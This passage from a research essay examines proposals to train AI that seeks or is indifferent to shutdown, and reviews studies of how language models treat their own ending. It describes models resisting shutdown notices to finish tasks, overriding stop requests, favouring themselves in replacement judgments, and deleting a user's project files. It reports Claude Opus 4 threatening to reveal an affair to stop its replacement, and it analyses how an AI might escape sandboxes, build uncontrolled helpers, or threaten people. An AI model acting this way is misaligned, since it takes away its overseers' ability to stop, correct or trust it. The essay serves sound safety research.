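where $\phi$ has a 1 for each feature of the goal and a 0 for every other feature, and $\tau^{-1}$ is the value at which learning levels off. Let that value be 4, and let an agent start from zero and learn to reach a red cross. Red and cross then have a value of 2 each. Next it learns to reach a black cross. Its cross is already worth 2, so the object is 2 short, and black and cross gain 1 each. The agent ends with 3 for cross, 1 for black and, still, 2 for red. Had it trained on the black cross alone, black and cross would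 have been worth 2 each. The old value for red has survived untouched, and the old value for cross has left less for black to gain.

In this simplified version, the value assigned to stop buttons would never change during training without them. In the full version, training on one feature can raise or lower the value of another, as Brown and Young observed in their agents, so an untested preference might also drift. Brown and Young used one kind of network in one kind of maze, with a single training run for each sequence of goals. Drift can also bring back old behavior. In the Pong experiments described earlier, agents that had stopped making a forbidden move sometimes started again.

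A tendency that affects behaviour only in rare situations may survive training better than one that affects every task. A model that does its tasks in order to be deleted goes through an extra step of reasoning each time, and training may well favour a model that simply does the tasks. A tendency to press a stop button if one ever appeared adds no reasoning to ordinary tasks, so training would not have this reason to remove it.

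### Possible goals and likely ones

The best remaining objection is that many goals fit any training record, so showing that one of them is possible does little to show that it is likely. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that their theorem has this limit. It shows that a policy with the wrong goal can be nearly optimal, but it does not model the inductive biases that determine whether training finds that policy.

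One common guess is that training finds the simplest goal that works. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to pick up substitutes that are easier to learn than the intended goal, because they rely on simpler features or come up more often. Ngo and colleagues suggest that "follow instructions" may be simpler to represent than "follow instructions in English" because it has fewer restrictions. By that reasoning, training might even favor "make this end" over "finish this task properly", which needs a separate idea of what finishing means for each task.

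But a goal that is easy to put into words may not be simple for a network. Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It followed colour and chose the gem in 89 percent of the cases they counted. Brown and Young's agents, also in mazes, tended to follow shape. Nobody could have predicted either preference from a verbal description of the goal, and it is at least as hard to judge how simple "make this end" is for a network.

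Correlation with reward is a firmer basis for prediction, and it supports the objector. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward, other things being equal. They also cite Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. On most tasks an agent has to keep running until the work is done, so ending itself coincides with success only at the last step. Longer and more varied tasks would give an agent that wanted to end more chances to exit early and lose reward, which would give the learner more evidence against that goal.

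In ordinary training, then, the last premise doesn't always hold, though it may be a reasonable assumption. Selection can't remove a goal that never affects the training record, but little in ordinary training would favor self-termination over the other goals that selection leaves in place. The assumption is weaker if developers want the AI to have this goal, because they can choose tasks in which shutdown accompanies reward far more consistently than survival does.

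## Proposals to train an AI that wants to be shut down

Ordinary training gives an AI little reason to want to be shut down, but developers could deliberately reward it for stopping. In a 2016 paper, Martin and colleagues showed that an ideal agent with only negative rewards takes any sure route to death. They ended by suggesting that such an agent could be useful because it would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, instead of improving itself into a superintelligence.

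Martin and colleagues presented an agent that wants to die as a new kind of tripwire, a device that stops an AI when it crosses some line. Earlier proposals required the designers to specify the line and enforce it, and a sufficiently intelligent AI might find a way around it. An agent that wants to die needs no line, because it is looking for a way to set off the device. Martin and colleagues called the proposal tentative and warned that such an agent would itself be a safety risk, and that giving it a reasonably safe way to destroy itself would be a significant design challenge. If the agent can't find a safe way to end itself, it has a reason to use a destructive one.

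### A single goal behind a locked door

In *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson propose an AI whose one final goal is to be shut down, and which values everything else only as a means to that. If it could reach its off-button, it would press it and be useless, so the developers would block access to the button until the AI had completed a task for them.

The barrier is also meant to detect dangerous abilities. If developers worry about hacking, they can keep the button in a safe that opens to anyone who cracks its codes. The AI then has to work for access unless it learns to hack, in which case it opens the safe and shuts down. If the worry is internet access, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. For a robot, they can put the button behind a locked door.

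Goldstein and Robinson claim three benefits. The first is that shutdown is easier to specify than a goal such as human flourishing. Developers could, for example, define shutdown as the AI's use of computing power falling below some threshold, and they have some idea of how to reward it.

The second benefit is less risk of what they call entrenchment. An AI whose goal is to make a thousand paperclips can never be completely certain that it has made them, so it may keep checking, gathering resources and making spares until it competes with people. An AI that wants to be shut down can't do any of this once it has succeeded, but it could still take precautions beforehand. Several of the objections are based on this possibility.

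The third benefit, the tripwire, is probably the main attraction. If the AI escapes its developers' control, it shuts itself down without anyone having to notice the escape.

Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, develops the tripwire with two nested sandboxes. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying ability can get out quickly, and a simple, reliable shutdown button sits just outside it. The outer sandbox is as strong as the developers can make it. Conitzer would either promise the AI shutdown in return for work, as Goldstein and Robinson do, or give it a secondary goal to pursue if it fails to shut itself down.

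Conitzer also lists what would have to be true for this to guarantee safety:

- Every dangerous level of ability lies above some lower level that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- People test an AI between those two levels before they try a stronger one.
- That AI escapes and presses the button immediately.
- People then stop building stronger AIs.

If all four conditions hold, nobody builds the dangerous AI, because an earlier one has already shut itself down and work has stopped. Conitzer offers this to show how much has to go right. The third condition depends on whether training can instil the goal at all. The last seems especially doubtful, since the obvious response to an expensive system that keeps shutting itself down is to strengthen the sandbox and try again.

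### How training could reward a shutdown

Goldstein and Robinson say fairly little about training. They suggest putting the agent in an environment with a shutdown button and giving it a large reward each time it presses the button. A workable version needs to keep the learner out of the agent's reach:

1. The developers start a process that runs a copy of the current parameters and give it access to a sandbox. The sandbox contains a switch that stops the process. The learner, the checkpoints and the log are on other machines.
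2. When the agent uses the switch, a supervising program confirms that the process has stopped and adds a reward to the log.
3. The learner updates the parameters as usual, and a new process starts with them.
4. In later episodes, the developers move the switch, change what it looks like, or lock it until the agent has finished a task.

Suppose an agent earns 1 for shutting down and 0 for everything else, with a discount factor of 0.99. If an unlocked switch is three steps away, using it at once gives a return of 0.97. If the developers unlock it only after a task that takes 50 steps, doing the task gives a return of 0.61. The agent therefore maximises its return by doing the task when the switch is locked and shutting down immediately when it isn't, which is the aim of the proposal.

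The agent might also try to pick the lock. If an attempt takes 20 steps and the agent can still do the 50-step task afterwards, trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above about 34 percent. For a 200-step task, the threshold falls to about 3 percent. An agent with some talent for lock-picking might therefore never reveal it on short tasks, and even a poor lock-picker would waste time on the lock when the task is long. Conitzer also worries about wasted effort, but thinks designers can ensure that the AI soon does better by giving up. He suggests barriers that an AI gets past either immediately or never.

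The scheme uses only components that training systems already have, but nobody seems to have published a test of it. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) names three approaches to the shutdown problem that have experimental support, and shutdown-seeking isn't one of them. The experiments on agents that end episodes early make it likely that this training would produce shutdown-seeking behaviour, but it is less certain that the AI would have shutdown as its goal.

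Developers can only simulate the erasure of every copy of the agent, so they would have to hope that an agent trained to delete dummy files would also delete the real ones.

### Telling the goal from its substitutes

Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge that the AI may come to care about the button instead of the shutdown. The AI would then have a reason to disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. They suggest building the goal deeper into reinforcement learning, perhaps by making all rewards negative, as in the theory of Martin and colleagues. But that gives an agent a reason to stop only as long as its prospects are bad, so the agent would still be pursuing a substitute for shutdown.

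The AI might also learn to maximise the number of times it shuts down, which would give it a reason to make sure someone keeps restarting it. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes how an agent that wants to shut down might come to find the steps towards shutdown rewarding in themselves, because they are useful to it. It would then have an incentive to stay on and keep taking those steps.

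To tell these goals apart, developers would need situations where the goals lead to different actions. They could disconnect the familiar button, install an unfamiliar switch that works, and tell the agent which one works. An agent that wants shutdown should use the switch. They could also tell the agent that shutdown earns nothing this time, while another action earns a reward and leaves the agent running. An agent that takes the reward probably wanted reward, not shutdown. An agent that keeps preparing when it could already reach the switch may have learned to value the preparations. The developers would have to keep the results of these tests out of training, or they would be teaching the agent to pass them.

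One commenter on the Goldstein and Robinson post predicted that a general-purpose model would fail such tests because it would learn to use the button only in the training world where the button brings reward, and would not look for one elsewhere. The natural remedy is to vary the route to shutdown, as in the last step above, but this works only if the variations include ordinary tasks. Otherwise the model could still learn to seek shutdown only in a certain kind of exercise.

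Passing a shutdown test wouldn't prove that a model wants to be shut down either. Every shutdown in training is temporary, so a model with some other long-term goal loses little by pressing the switch when it suspects a test. Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal doesn't help against a dangerous AI that imitates a safe one until its release.

In the comments they pointed to a way to avoid this training. Some programs, such as AutoGPT, run a language model in a loop and state the goal in plain English, so a developer could write that the goal is to be shut down. Conitzer's caution applies here. A prompt is only one influence on what a language model does, and a model that has learned to always complete its assignments might put off the shutdown until it had finished its secondary task as thoroughly as possible.

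### Copies and successors

The 2023 forum proposal had already prompted the question of how to define "itself" when identical copies exist. A commenter on the Goldstein and Robinson post raised it in more detail. A language model may run as many instances at once, on several machines or through a company's servers. Developers also compress and fine-tune models, and merge them with others. The commenter doubted that there was any fact about which of these count as the same AI. Under a strict mathematical definition of identity, even a slightly altered copy is a different model, so an AI that wanted only to shut itself down would have no reason to care whether that copy kept running.

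Goldstein and Robinson answered that an AI with human-level general intelligence would have some idea of what counts as itself, and that a definition of shutdown could use that idea. For an agent that keeps a written memory, they suggested defining shutdown as the point when it stops adding to that memory. The commenter replied that such an agent could keep the same text elsewhere and carry on, even copying itself to other machines.

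The commenter seems to be right that the memory definition is too narrow to be safe. An AI's own idea of itself might also be too narrow. Goldstein and Robinson note in their draft that an AI with unusual views on personal identity might believe it ceases to exist whenever it changes. In training, the supervising program can avoid the philosophical question by checking whether a particular process has stopped. That would be enough for an AI confined to that process, but not for one that had already spread beyond it.

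An AI that has to finish a large project before it can shut down may build helper AIs, which may not share its goal of being shut down. The commenter added that selection would then favour the helpers, because AIs that don't shut themselves down are the ones that remain. Goldstein and Robinson replied that an AI designing a helper faces the same risk of it misbehaving as people do when they design an AI, and would have the same reason to make it seek shutdown.

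Another commenter pointed out that the AI could keep its helper under control. The first AI would get what it wanted if the helper behaved well until people accepted the finished project and shut the first AI down. The helper could then pursue whatever it liked. This is a serious gap in the reply, because an AI that expects to be off by tomorrow, unlike people, has no reason to care what its helper does next year unless the helper might switch it back on.

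### Harm on the way out

Several people objected that an AI determined to stay off might remove anyone who could restart it, for instance by starting a nuclear war. Goldstein and Robinson think it would do better to shut itself down immediately, because people might stop it if it tried to disempower them first. But people usually stop a dangerous AI by shutting it down, which is what this one wants. A failed attempt to disempower people would keep the AI from getting what it wants only if they kept it running or later restarted it.

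An AI that wants only a temporary shutdown has less reason to prevent a restart. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it may still protect itself while it is off, especially if it has a second goal to return to. One commenter concluded that the AI would have to want to be off without minding being turned on again. It's hard to see how training would distinguish this goal from a wish never to run again, because a policy with either goal would press the same switch.

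Conitzer's solution is to make the preferred way of shutting down very easy and to specify the goal more fully. An AI that wants only to press the button may find a way to press it without shutting down, while one that wants only to shut down may do so by blowing up the world. Conitzer therefore proposes an AI that wants to press the button and thereby shut itself down, quickly and with little effect on anything else. Keeping that effect small is itself an unsolved problem, though research on limiting an AI's side effects may help.

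He also raises the possibility that, under some theories of rational choice, the AI should help other AIs shut down before it shuts itself down, because its decision to help is evidence that similar AIs would help it. Making the goal exclude outside help might remove this incentive.

A more ordinary worry is that the AI will misbehave so that people switch it off. Commenters argued that failing disastrously is much easier than finishing a hard task. In the numerical example above, the agent gets a return of 0.95 if it causes an incident that gets it shut down within five steps, compared with 0.13 for completing the 200-step task.

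Goldstein and Robinson discuss the milder case of an AI that manipulates people into shutting it down. They see this mainly as a loss of usefulness, because the AI is off afterwards and its developers can start again. To avoid that loss, they suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs only during development, though the final product would then lack the tripwire. They also suggest two kinds of shutdown, a "happy" one that the AI wants and a "sad" one that it wants to avoid, so that people could respond to bad behaviour with the sad one.

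The harm a shutdown-seeking AI might do before it is shut down is harder to dismiss. One commenter argued that any AI whose success depends on what people do might make threats, and that people should commit to obeying a shutdown-seeker's plausible threats immediately. They would lose the AI's services, but the commenter expected this policy to encourage better alignment over time. Another commenter compared a shutdown-seeker with an AI that threatens to blow up a building unless someone pays for a staples factory. The staples AI takes a risk by making the threat, because being switched off would defeat its plan, whereas switching off a shutdown-seeker gives it what it demanded. The second commenter also saw no reason why a shutdown-seeker would stop at threats if carrying them out got it switched off sooner.

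Developers could withhold the reward when a shutdown follows bad behaviour, which is close to the idea of a sad shutdown. The AI would then aim to be shut down after behaving well, so the developers would again have to specify good behaviour. This would remove much of the first claimed benefit, that shutdown is easy to define.

### Training for indifference instead

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, reject shutdown-seeking partly because such an AI might misbehave to get itself shut down, or do serious harm to keep anyone from turning it back on. They also expect an agent that gives something up to hasten its own shutdown to be less useful. They prefer an agent that doesn't care when it is shut down.

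In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) describes the aim as an agent that shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing, even when they must give up something to do so. One of these conditions is that the agent's preferences are complete, meaning that of any two outcomes it either prefers one or values both exactly equally. If it values a longer run and a shorter run exactly equally, a slight improvement to either would make it prefer that one, and so want to keep going or to stop.

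Thornley proposes giving the agent preferences only between runs of the same length. It should choose at random between runs of different lengths, even if one of them is made slightly better. He and his colleagues define preference by behaviour, so an agent that always picks A over B prefers A, and one that picks randomly between them has no preference.

To train this, the developers group many short runs, called mini-episodes, into a longer series. All the runs start in what looks to the agent like the same situation, and it can't remember the earlier ones. In a simple grid world where the agent collects coins, the reward for a coin of value $c$ in the $i$-th run is

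$$r(c)=\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\left(\frac{c}{m}\right).$$

Here $m$ is the most coin value the agent could have collected in a run of the length it chose, so the best short run and the best long run both earn a reward of 1 before discounting. The number of available lengths is $k$, and $a$ is the number of times the agent has already chosen the current length in this series. Because $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, choosing the same length repeatedly shrinks the reward. DReST stands for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories.

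With $\lambda$ at 0.9, two lengths and 32 runs, an agent that always picks the same length and plays it perfectly scores about 15.9 in total. One that chooses by a fair coin toss each time averages about 32.7. Strict alternation would score about 32.9, so the agent must not be able to remember its earlier choices. Thornley and colleagues prove that, without this memory, any policy with the highest expected score chooses all the lengths equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

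They first tested the scheme with a simple version of REINFORCE in small grid worlds, each with coins, walls and a button that postponed shutdown by a few steps. The agents learned to vary how long they went before shutdown and to collect coins well, and they didn't need many more runs than agents with an ordinary reward. But each agent trained in a single world, so the experiments didn't test whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one.

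Cullen and colleagues tested that with neural networks. They trained agents for 100 million steps on 976 grid worlds, many of which were rotated, reflected or shifted versions of the same designs. They then tested the agents on 200 worlds based on designs the agents had never seen. They also fine-tuned language models on 400 written versions of the task, each with five options, such as pressing the button and taking the larger coin. According to the summary post for *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, both small by current standards.

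They measured neutrality as $-\sum_l p_l\log_2 p_l$, where $p_l$ is the probability of choosing length $l$. With two lengths, this is 1 if the agent is equally likely to choose either and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coin value that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| Training method | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, grid worlds | 0.74 | 0.75 |
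| A2C, grid worlds | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| RLOO, language models | 1.0 | 0.96 |

All three are policy-gradient methods. The grid-world agents were 11 percent (PPO) and 18 percent (A2C) more useful than agents trained on the plain value of the coins, perhaps because random choices reduce overfitting. Their neutrality is less impressive than it may look, because an agent that chose one length 79 percent of the time in every world would also score about 0.75.

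The definition of usefulness is also generous. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that it measures performance relative to the length of the run. If the short run offers a coin worth 2 and the long run one worth 4, a perfectly neutral agent gets the maximum usefulness score but collects 3 on average, a quarter less than an agent that always postpones shutdown. Cullen and colleagues chose this definition deliberately, because an agent that always took the 4 would prefer the longer run.

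It would be alarming if a deployed AI chose at random between accepting shutdown and resisting it. Thornley and colleagues answer that a deployed AI rarely chooses outright how long it runs before shutdown, because its actions only change the probabilities of different lengths. They argue that if the AI has no preference between lengths, and some other plausible conditions hold, it will ignore those probabilities and add up how well it would do at each length.

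For example, suppose an AI that accepts shutdown has a 90 percent chance of a short run worth 2 and a 10 percent chance of a long run worth 4. Resisting would reverse the odds but take effort, leaving the short run worth 1.5 and the long run 3.5. An ordinary maximiser compares expected values of 2.2 and 3.3, so it resists. The neutral agent compares 2 + 4 with 1.5 + 3.5, so it does not. An AI that wanted shutdown would also accept it here, but unlike the neutral agent, it would have a reason to give something up or cause trouble to bring shutdown forward.

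This inference from grid worlds to deployed AIs rests on theory. The experiments measured how agents choose lengths and collect coins, not whether they would resist shutdown when resisting meant giving something up. The language models directed a character in a game described to them, so their choices didn't affect how long the models themselves would run. Cullen and colleagues call experiments in larger and more realistic environments a priority.

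Still, the results are relevant to the forum commenter's objection. Goldstein and Robinson expected shutdown-seeking to be easier to train than an earlier form of indifference, which required an exact balance between the value of shutdown and that of other goals. Thornley's version of indifference needs no exact balance, and it now has experimental support that shutdown-seeking lacks. In the experiments, each run ended in a simulated shutdown, and the learner continued afterward. The agents often allowed early shutdown, even when a longer run offered more coins, because their training had rewarded them for doing so.

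## How current language models treat their own ending

Developers train today's language models partly by reinforcement learning, much of it on tasks with checkable answers. No one has reported rewarding the models discussed here for seeking shutdown. How these models respond when someone tries to stop them, or when they could stop unprompted, therefore gives some idea of how models tend to treat stopping after ordinary training. The forum commenter's argument suggests that models would keep going until the work is done. Some do resist interruption, but some also leave conversations or give up.

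### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In the best-known test, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research asked thirteen models to solve a series of maths problems, running a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the model received a notice that the next use of the command would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. When the prompt included an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 percent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2 percent only when the instruction ranked shutdown above everything else.

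Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* rebuilt the test to find out why models resist. It focused mainly on Gemini 2.5 Pro and used a stricter standard, counting a model as compliant only if it immediately ran the command that would shut it down. When the initial instructions didn't mention shutdown, Gemini complied in 7 percent of 1,000 runs. In the others, it typically tried to submit its answers early, save them, or read the shutdown script. When the instructions warned that a shutdown notice might come and told it to comply, it did so in 84 percent of runs. In the runs where it still didn't comply, its written reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress, and in 89 percent of them the reasoning also raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle.

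The researchers then told Gemini that shutdown took priority over the maths and that it should comply by running the command as usual. It did so in all 1,000 runs. It also complied every time in two variations. In one, they added that they would wipe it and that a newer model would replace it. In the other, the notice arrived only after it had submitted its answers. In each of these three conditions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs. A model that valued its own survival should have resisted most when it expected to be wiped, and it would have had as much reason to resist after finishing the maths as before. Google DeepMind concluded that the models had been unsure which of two conflicting instructions took priority.

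That explanation has some gaps. The rerun left out Grok 4, which had resisted the most. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than Google DeepMind's, even in Google DeepMind's version of the test. *The Law of Stop* (2026) also points out that models resisted more when Palisade moved the instruction about shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt. The system prompt holds a developer's standing instructions, so one would expect the instruction to carry more weight there.

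In the comments on the post, a critic objected that "ambiguity" misses what is interesting. The critic argued that staying on helps with almost any goal, and that a model that resists shutdown to finish its maths has made that inference. On this view, clear instructions outweigh the inference without removing it, and more reinforcement learning on long tasks will probably strengthen it. One of the researchers replied by distinguishing a narrow form of this reasoning from a general one. In the narrow form, the model avoids shutdown because it would prevent this particular task. In the general form, reinforcement learning has left the model with a tendency to preserve itself whenever it has the choice. The critic saw no real difference, since a model that thought harder would apply the narrow reasoning more widely. But a general tendency should also have appeared once the maths was done, and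 it didn't, so the narrow form fits these results better. Neither side can rule out that the models complied because the situation looked like a test.

In all of these experiments, someone other than the model ends the running process (or the model itself, in the version with wiping). The results are good evidence that the models tend to finish assigned work. They aren't evidence of a goal of surviving, and perfect compliance isn't evidence of a wish to be shut down, because the prompt had told the models to comply.

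### Stop requests in ordinary work

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, tested newer models on more varied work. The team includes Elliott Thornley, who proposed training agents to be indifferent to shutdown. They used records of agents fixing software (SWE-bench Verified), agents working at a command line (Terminal-Bench 2), and real developers working with AI (SWE-chat). They cut each record at ten points, inserted one of six requests to stop, and asked the model under test to respond. Because a sudden order to stop might come from an attacker, the model could first ask to have the sender's digital signature checked.

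Across 63,000 tests of seven models, the models failed to comply with requests to stop 0.8 percent of the time on SWE-bench, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat, on average. The rates differed widely between models. The team also ran a smaller set of tests without the signature check. In a third set, also without the check, they hid the requests in files and data that the agent read while working, where it ought to ignore them. The Terminal-Bench results follow.

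| Model | Failed to stop, check available | Failed to stop, no check | Stopped for a hidden request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

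Fable 5, an Anthropic model, ignored almost a quarter of genuine requests to stop when it couldn't verify them, but none when it could. It ignored all but one of the hidden requests. Gemini 3.1 Pro, by contrast, stopped for almost anyone who asked. If a test gives a model no way to verify a request, researchers could therefore mistake its caution about attackers for a wish to keep running.

Distrust explains only some of the failures to comply. On SWE-chat, about 61 percent came after the check had confirmed that the request was genuine. A second program classified the reasons models gave. On Terminal-Bench, the most common were that the request looked suspicious (39 percent of failures) and that the task came first (22 percent). On SWE-bench, 14 percent of failures included a claim that the work was nearly finished, and the failure rate rose from 0.3 percent near the start of a record to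 1.2 percent near the end. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a deadline, writing "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget".

The reasons that Biyani and colleagues list separately don't include a wish to go on existing, though their "other" category might contain some cases, and models gave no reason for about half of the failures on SWE-bench. Models complied most readily when the message said that someone had cancelled the task and that nobody would use the changes, as one would expect if they continue mainly to finish useful work. The cancellation message didn't mention terminating the model, so a model that feared termination might also have complied with it more readily. But on SWE-chat the request that models resisted most, "Stop now, please", didn't mention termination either.

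These tests involve the end of a task or of a running process, and each measures a single response to a recorded history that the model usually hadn't produced itself. They show that the tendency to finish appears in realistic work as well as in a maths puzzle, and that in the strongest models a verified request overrides it almost every time.

### Judging a replacement

Shutdown tests involve an interruption, whereas *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model would recommend its own replacement. Each of its 1,000 invented scenarios gives test scores for a system in use and for a candidate replacement that is up to five percentage points better on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as the candidate. The self-preservation rate is the share of scenarios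 in which the model recommended keeping the current system when it played that system, but replacing it when it played the candidate.

Of 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40 percent. A version of Grok 4 without reasoning reached 77.7 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 3.5 percent. Models in the system's role often mentioned switching costs that were not in the scenario, but dismissed the same costs when in the candidate's role. The reversals were most common when the candidate was less than two points better.

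Migliarini and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards self-preservation, but a simpler explanation is that the model argues for whichever side the prompt assigns to it, which would produce the same score. A candidate that isn't in use yet has nothing to preserve, so half of the pattern consists of a model promoting itself. The result shows that models tend to favour their assigned role in written recommendations. Showing that a model cares whether its own parameters stay in use would take a different test.

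### Leaving a conversation

A model that stops unprompted is closer to what the forum commenter had in mind. Ensign, Sleight and Fish (2025), in *The LLM Has Left The Chat*, gave models three ways to leave a conversation: a tool they could call, a phrase they could output, and an inserted question asking whether they wanted to leave. The researchers replayed real conversations between people and chatbots and had three fairly small open models respond to every user message.

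The models left between 0.3 and 32 percent of the conversations, depending on the model and the method. Ensign and colleagues think the higher figures are inflated, because about 22 percent of the departures after the inserted question were false positives, and models left up to four times as often when the earlier replies in the conversation came from a different model. Correcting for both, they estimate that models leave 0.06 to 7 percent of conversations. On a separate set of 1,630 prompts they wrote to provoke departures, the median rate was 1.7 percent for OpenAI's models, 2.2 percent for Anthropic's and 3.9 percent for open models.

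Many departures followed abuse or harmful requests, but others had less obvious causes. Models left when a user asked them to play a role, described something disgusting, or insisted that the user was the assistant. They also left after messages about their own shutdown, such as a user asking whether the model was scared. Qwen2.5-7B sometimes left after a user correctly pointed out a mistake, and gave as its reason that it no longer trusted itself to provide accurate information.

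Leaving a conversation seems to be more than a form of refusal, which developers do train into models. The models left up to 13 percent of the real conversations without refusing anything. Jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions, made two Qwen models refuse less and leave more. With some jailbreaks, these models left without refusing in up to 34 percent of cases, compared with 0 to 2 percent normally.

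When a model leaves a conversation, it ends only that conversation, and the same parameters go on answering other users. This is the mildest sense of self-termination, comparable to ending an episode. Leaving is a behaviour, and because models do it repeatedly in similar situations, it also indicates a disposition. It doesn't indicate a goal of ending conversations, since a model with that goal would presumably leave harmless ones too, and most models rarely did.

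Ensign and colleagues note that developers do not intentionally or directly select for leaving, so their result poses a problem for the view that training removes every tendency to stop. It doesn't clearly refute the commenter's last premise, though. That premise is about what training selects against, and most models had presumably never had an exit during training. Their tendency to leave resembles the untested wish to press a stop button in the maze example. However, at least one model had a real exit before the study came out. By July 2025, Claude Opus 4 had a tool for ending conversations, with instructions to use it only as a last resort.

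### Self-reproach and giving up

In mid-2025, users of Google's Gemini began posting messages in which it insulted itself. *Self-loathing AI* (2025) reproduces one from a programming session, in which Gemini wrote that it quit, called itself a fool, recommended finding "a more competent assistant" and said it was deleting the entire project. According to Engadget, it then deleted the code files it had created. PC Gamer describes another case, in which Gemini failed to fix a fault and wrote "I am a disgrace" 86 times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product lead at Google, called the problem "an annoying infinite looping bug".

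A looping bug would explain the repetition, but not why the repeated text was self-reproach. Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026), in *Gemma Needs Help*, studied such messages under controlled conditions. They gave nine models puzzles and questions, including unsolvable number puzzles, and repeatedly told each model that its answer was wrong. Another model rated the replies for frustration on a scale from 0 to 10. After eight rounds, more than 70 percent of conversations with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, contained replies that scored 5 or higher. Gemini showed a milder version of this pattern. The figure was below 1 percent for every model from other developers.

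The worst replies combined despair with quitting, and some became incoherent text in capital letters. Gemini Flash sometimes quit more coherently, writing that it would no longer respond to messages containing "Wrong" or "Incorrect". However, the study measured distress in the wording and did not count how often a model actually stopped work.

Soligo and colleagues mention press reports of "attempts at self-termination", but in the message above, Gemini was deleting its work, not itself. Its process kept running and its parameters were never at risk. At most, quitting ended the task. The episode is even weaker evidence about goals, because the language of giving up is common in human writing and a model can produce it without choosing its actions to end anything.

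The study is more informative about selection. The researchers paired 280 of Gemma's frustrated replies with calm replies to the same questions, then used direct preference optimisation to train Gemma to prefer the calm ones. This method adjusts a model using pairs of better and worse answers instead of scoring new episodes. Frustrated replies fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent, even though all the pairs came from number puzzles and the tests also included other kinds of question. This result fits the commenter's last premise, since a little training nearly removed the tendency wherever the model started out calm. But the tendency remained in a situation the new training didn't cover. When the researchers had the retrained model continue replies that were already desperate, 38 percent of its continuations still scored 5 or more, about the same as for a version of Gemma without any assistant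 training.

### What models write about retirement and deletion

Anthropic reports that in its own tests, which used fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced being taken offline, especially if its successor didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means but resorted to harmful ones when it had no others. In the best-known scenario, the model read invented emails implying that a supervisor was having an affair and planned to shut the model down at five o'clock. It threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

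In that scenario, the model kept looking for ways to stop a replacement after the gentler ones had run out. This is closer to goal-directed action than anything in the maths test, but the goal is less clear. If the model's only goal had been to keep running, its successor's values should have made no difference. Its goal may have been to protect certain values, with survival as a means, or it may have been continuing a story with a fairly obvious plot.

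In later statements, Claude distinguishes between retirement and deletion. *Model Welfare* summarises Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 report on that model's abilities and behaviour. When seven versions of Claude rated how they felt about 18 aspects of their situation, they gave some of the lowest ratings to retirement and to having no say over their successors. The summary also reports that Mythos Preview regarded retirement as acceptable if Anthropic archived its weights instead of deleting them. On this evidence, it would accept the end of its running processes but not the loss of every copy, which the forum proposal requires.

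These answers closely match Anthropic's policy. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* describes the company's commitment to preserve the weights of retired models and to interview the models before retirement. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 under this procedure on 5 January 2026. According to The Decoder, the company acknowledges that context and other factors can shape what a model says in such an interview. Anthropic also regards training in how models relate to their retirement as part of the remedy for what Opus 4 did. A model's calm statement about being archived may therefore show that this training worked, or that the model has learned the expected answer. Nobody has reported a test of whether a model that is calm in an interview would act differently if its deletion were really imminent.

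### Before and after reinforcement learning

None of these studies isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. That would take two versions of a model that differ only in that stage of training, tested under the same conditions.

Migliarini and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of reinforcement learning. They compared two versions of Qwen3-30B built on the same base model, one of which had gone through reinforcement learning to make it reason at length before answering. The self-preservation rate was 76.6 percent for the ordinary version and 33.2 percent for the reasoning version, but this drop could come entirely from thinking before answering. The researchers also tested the smaller Qwen3-8B with its reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the parameters unchanged, and found a gap of almost the same size. Its rate was 41.6 percent with reasoning and 85.6 percent without.

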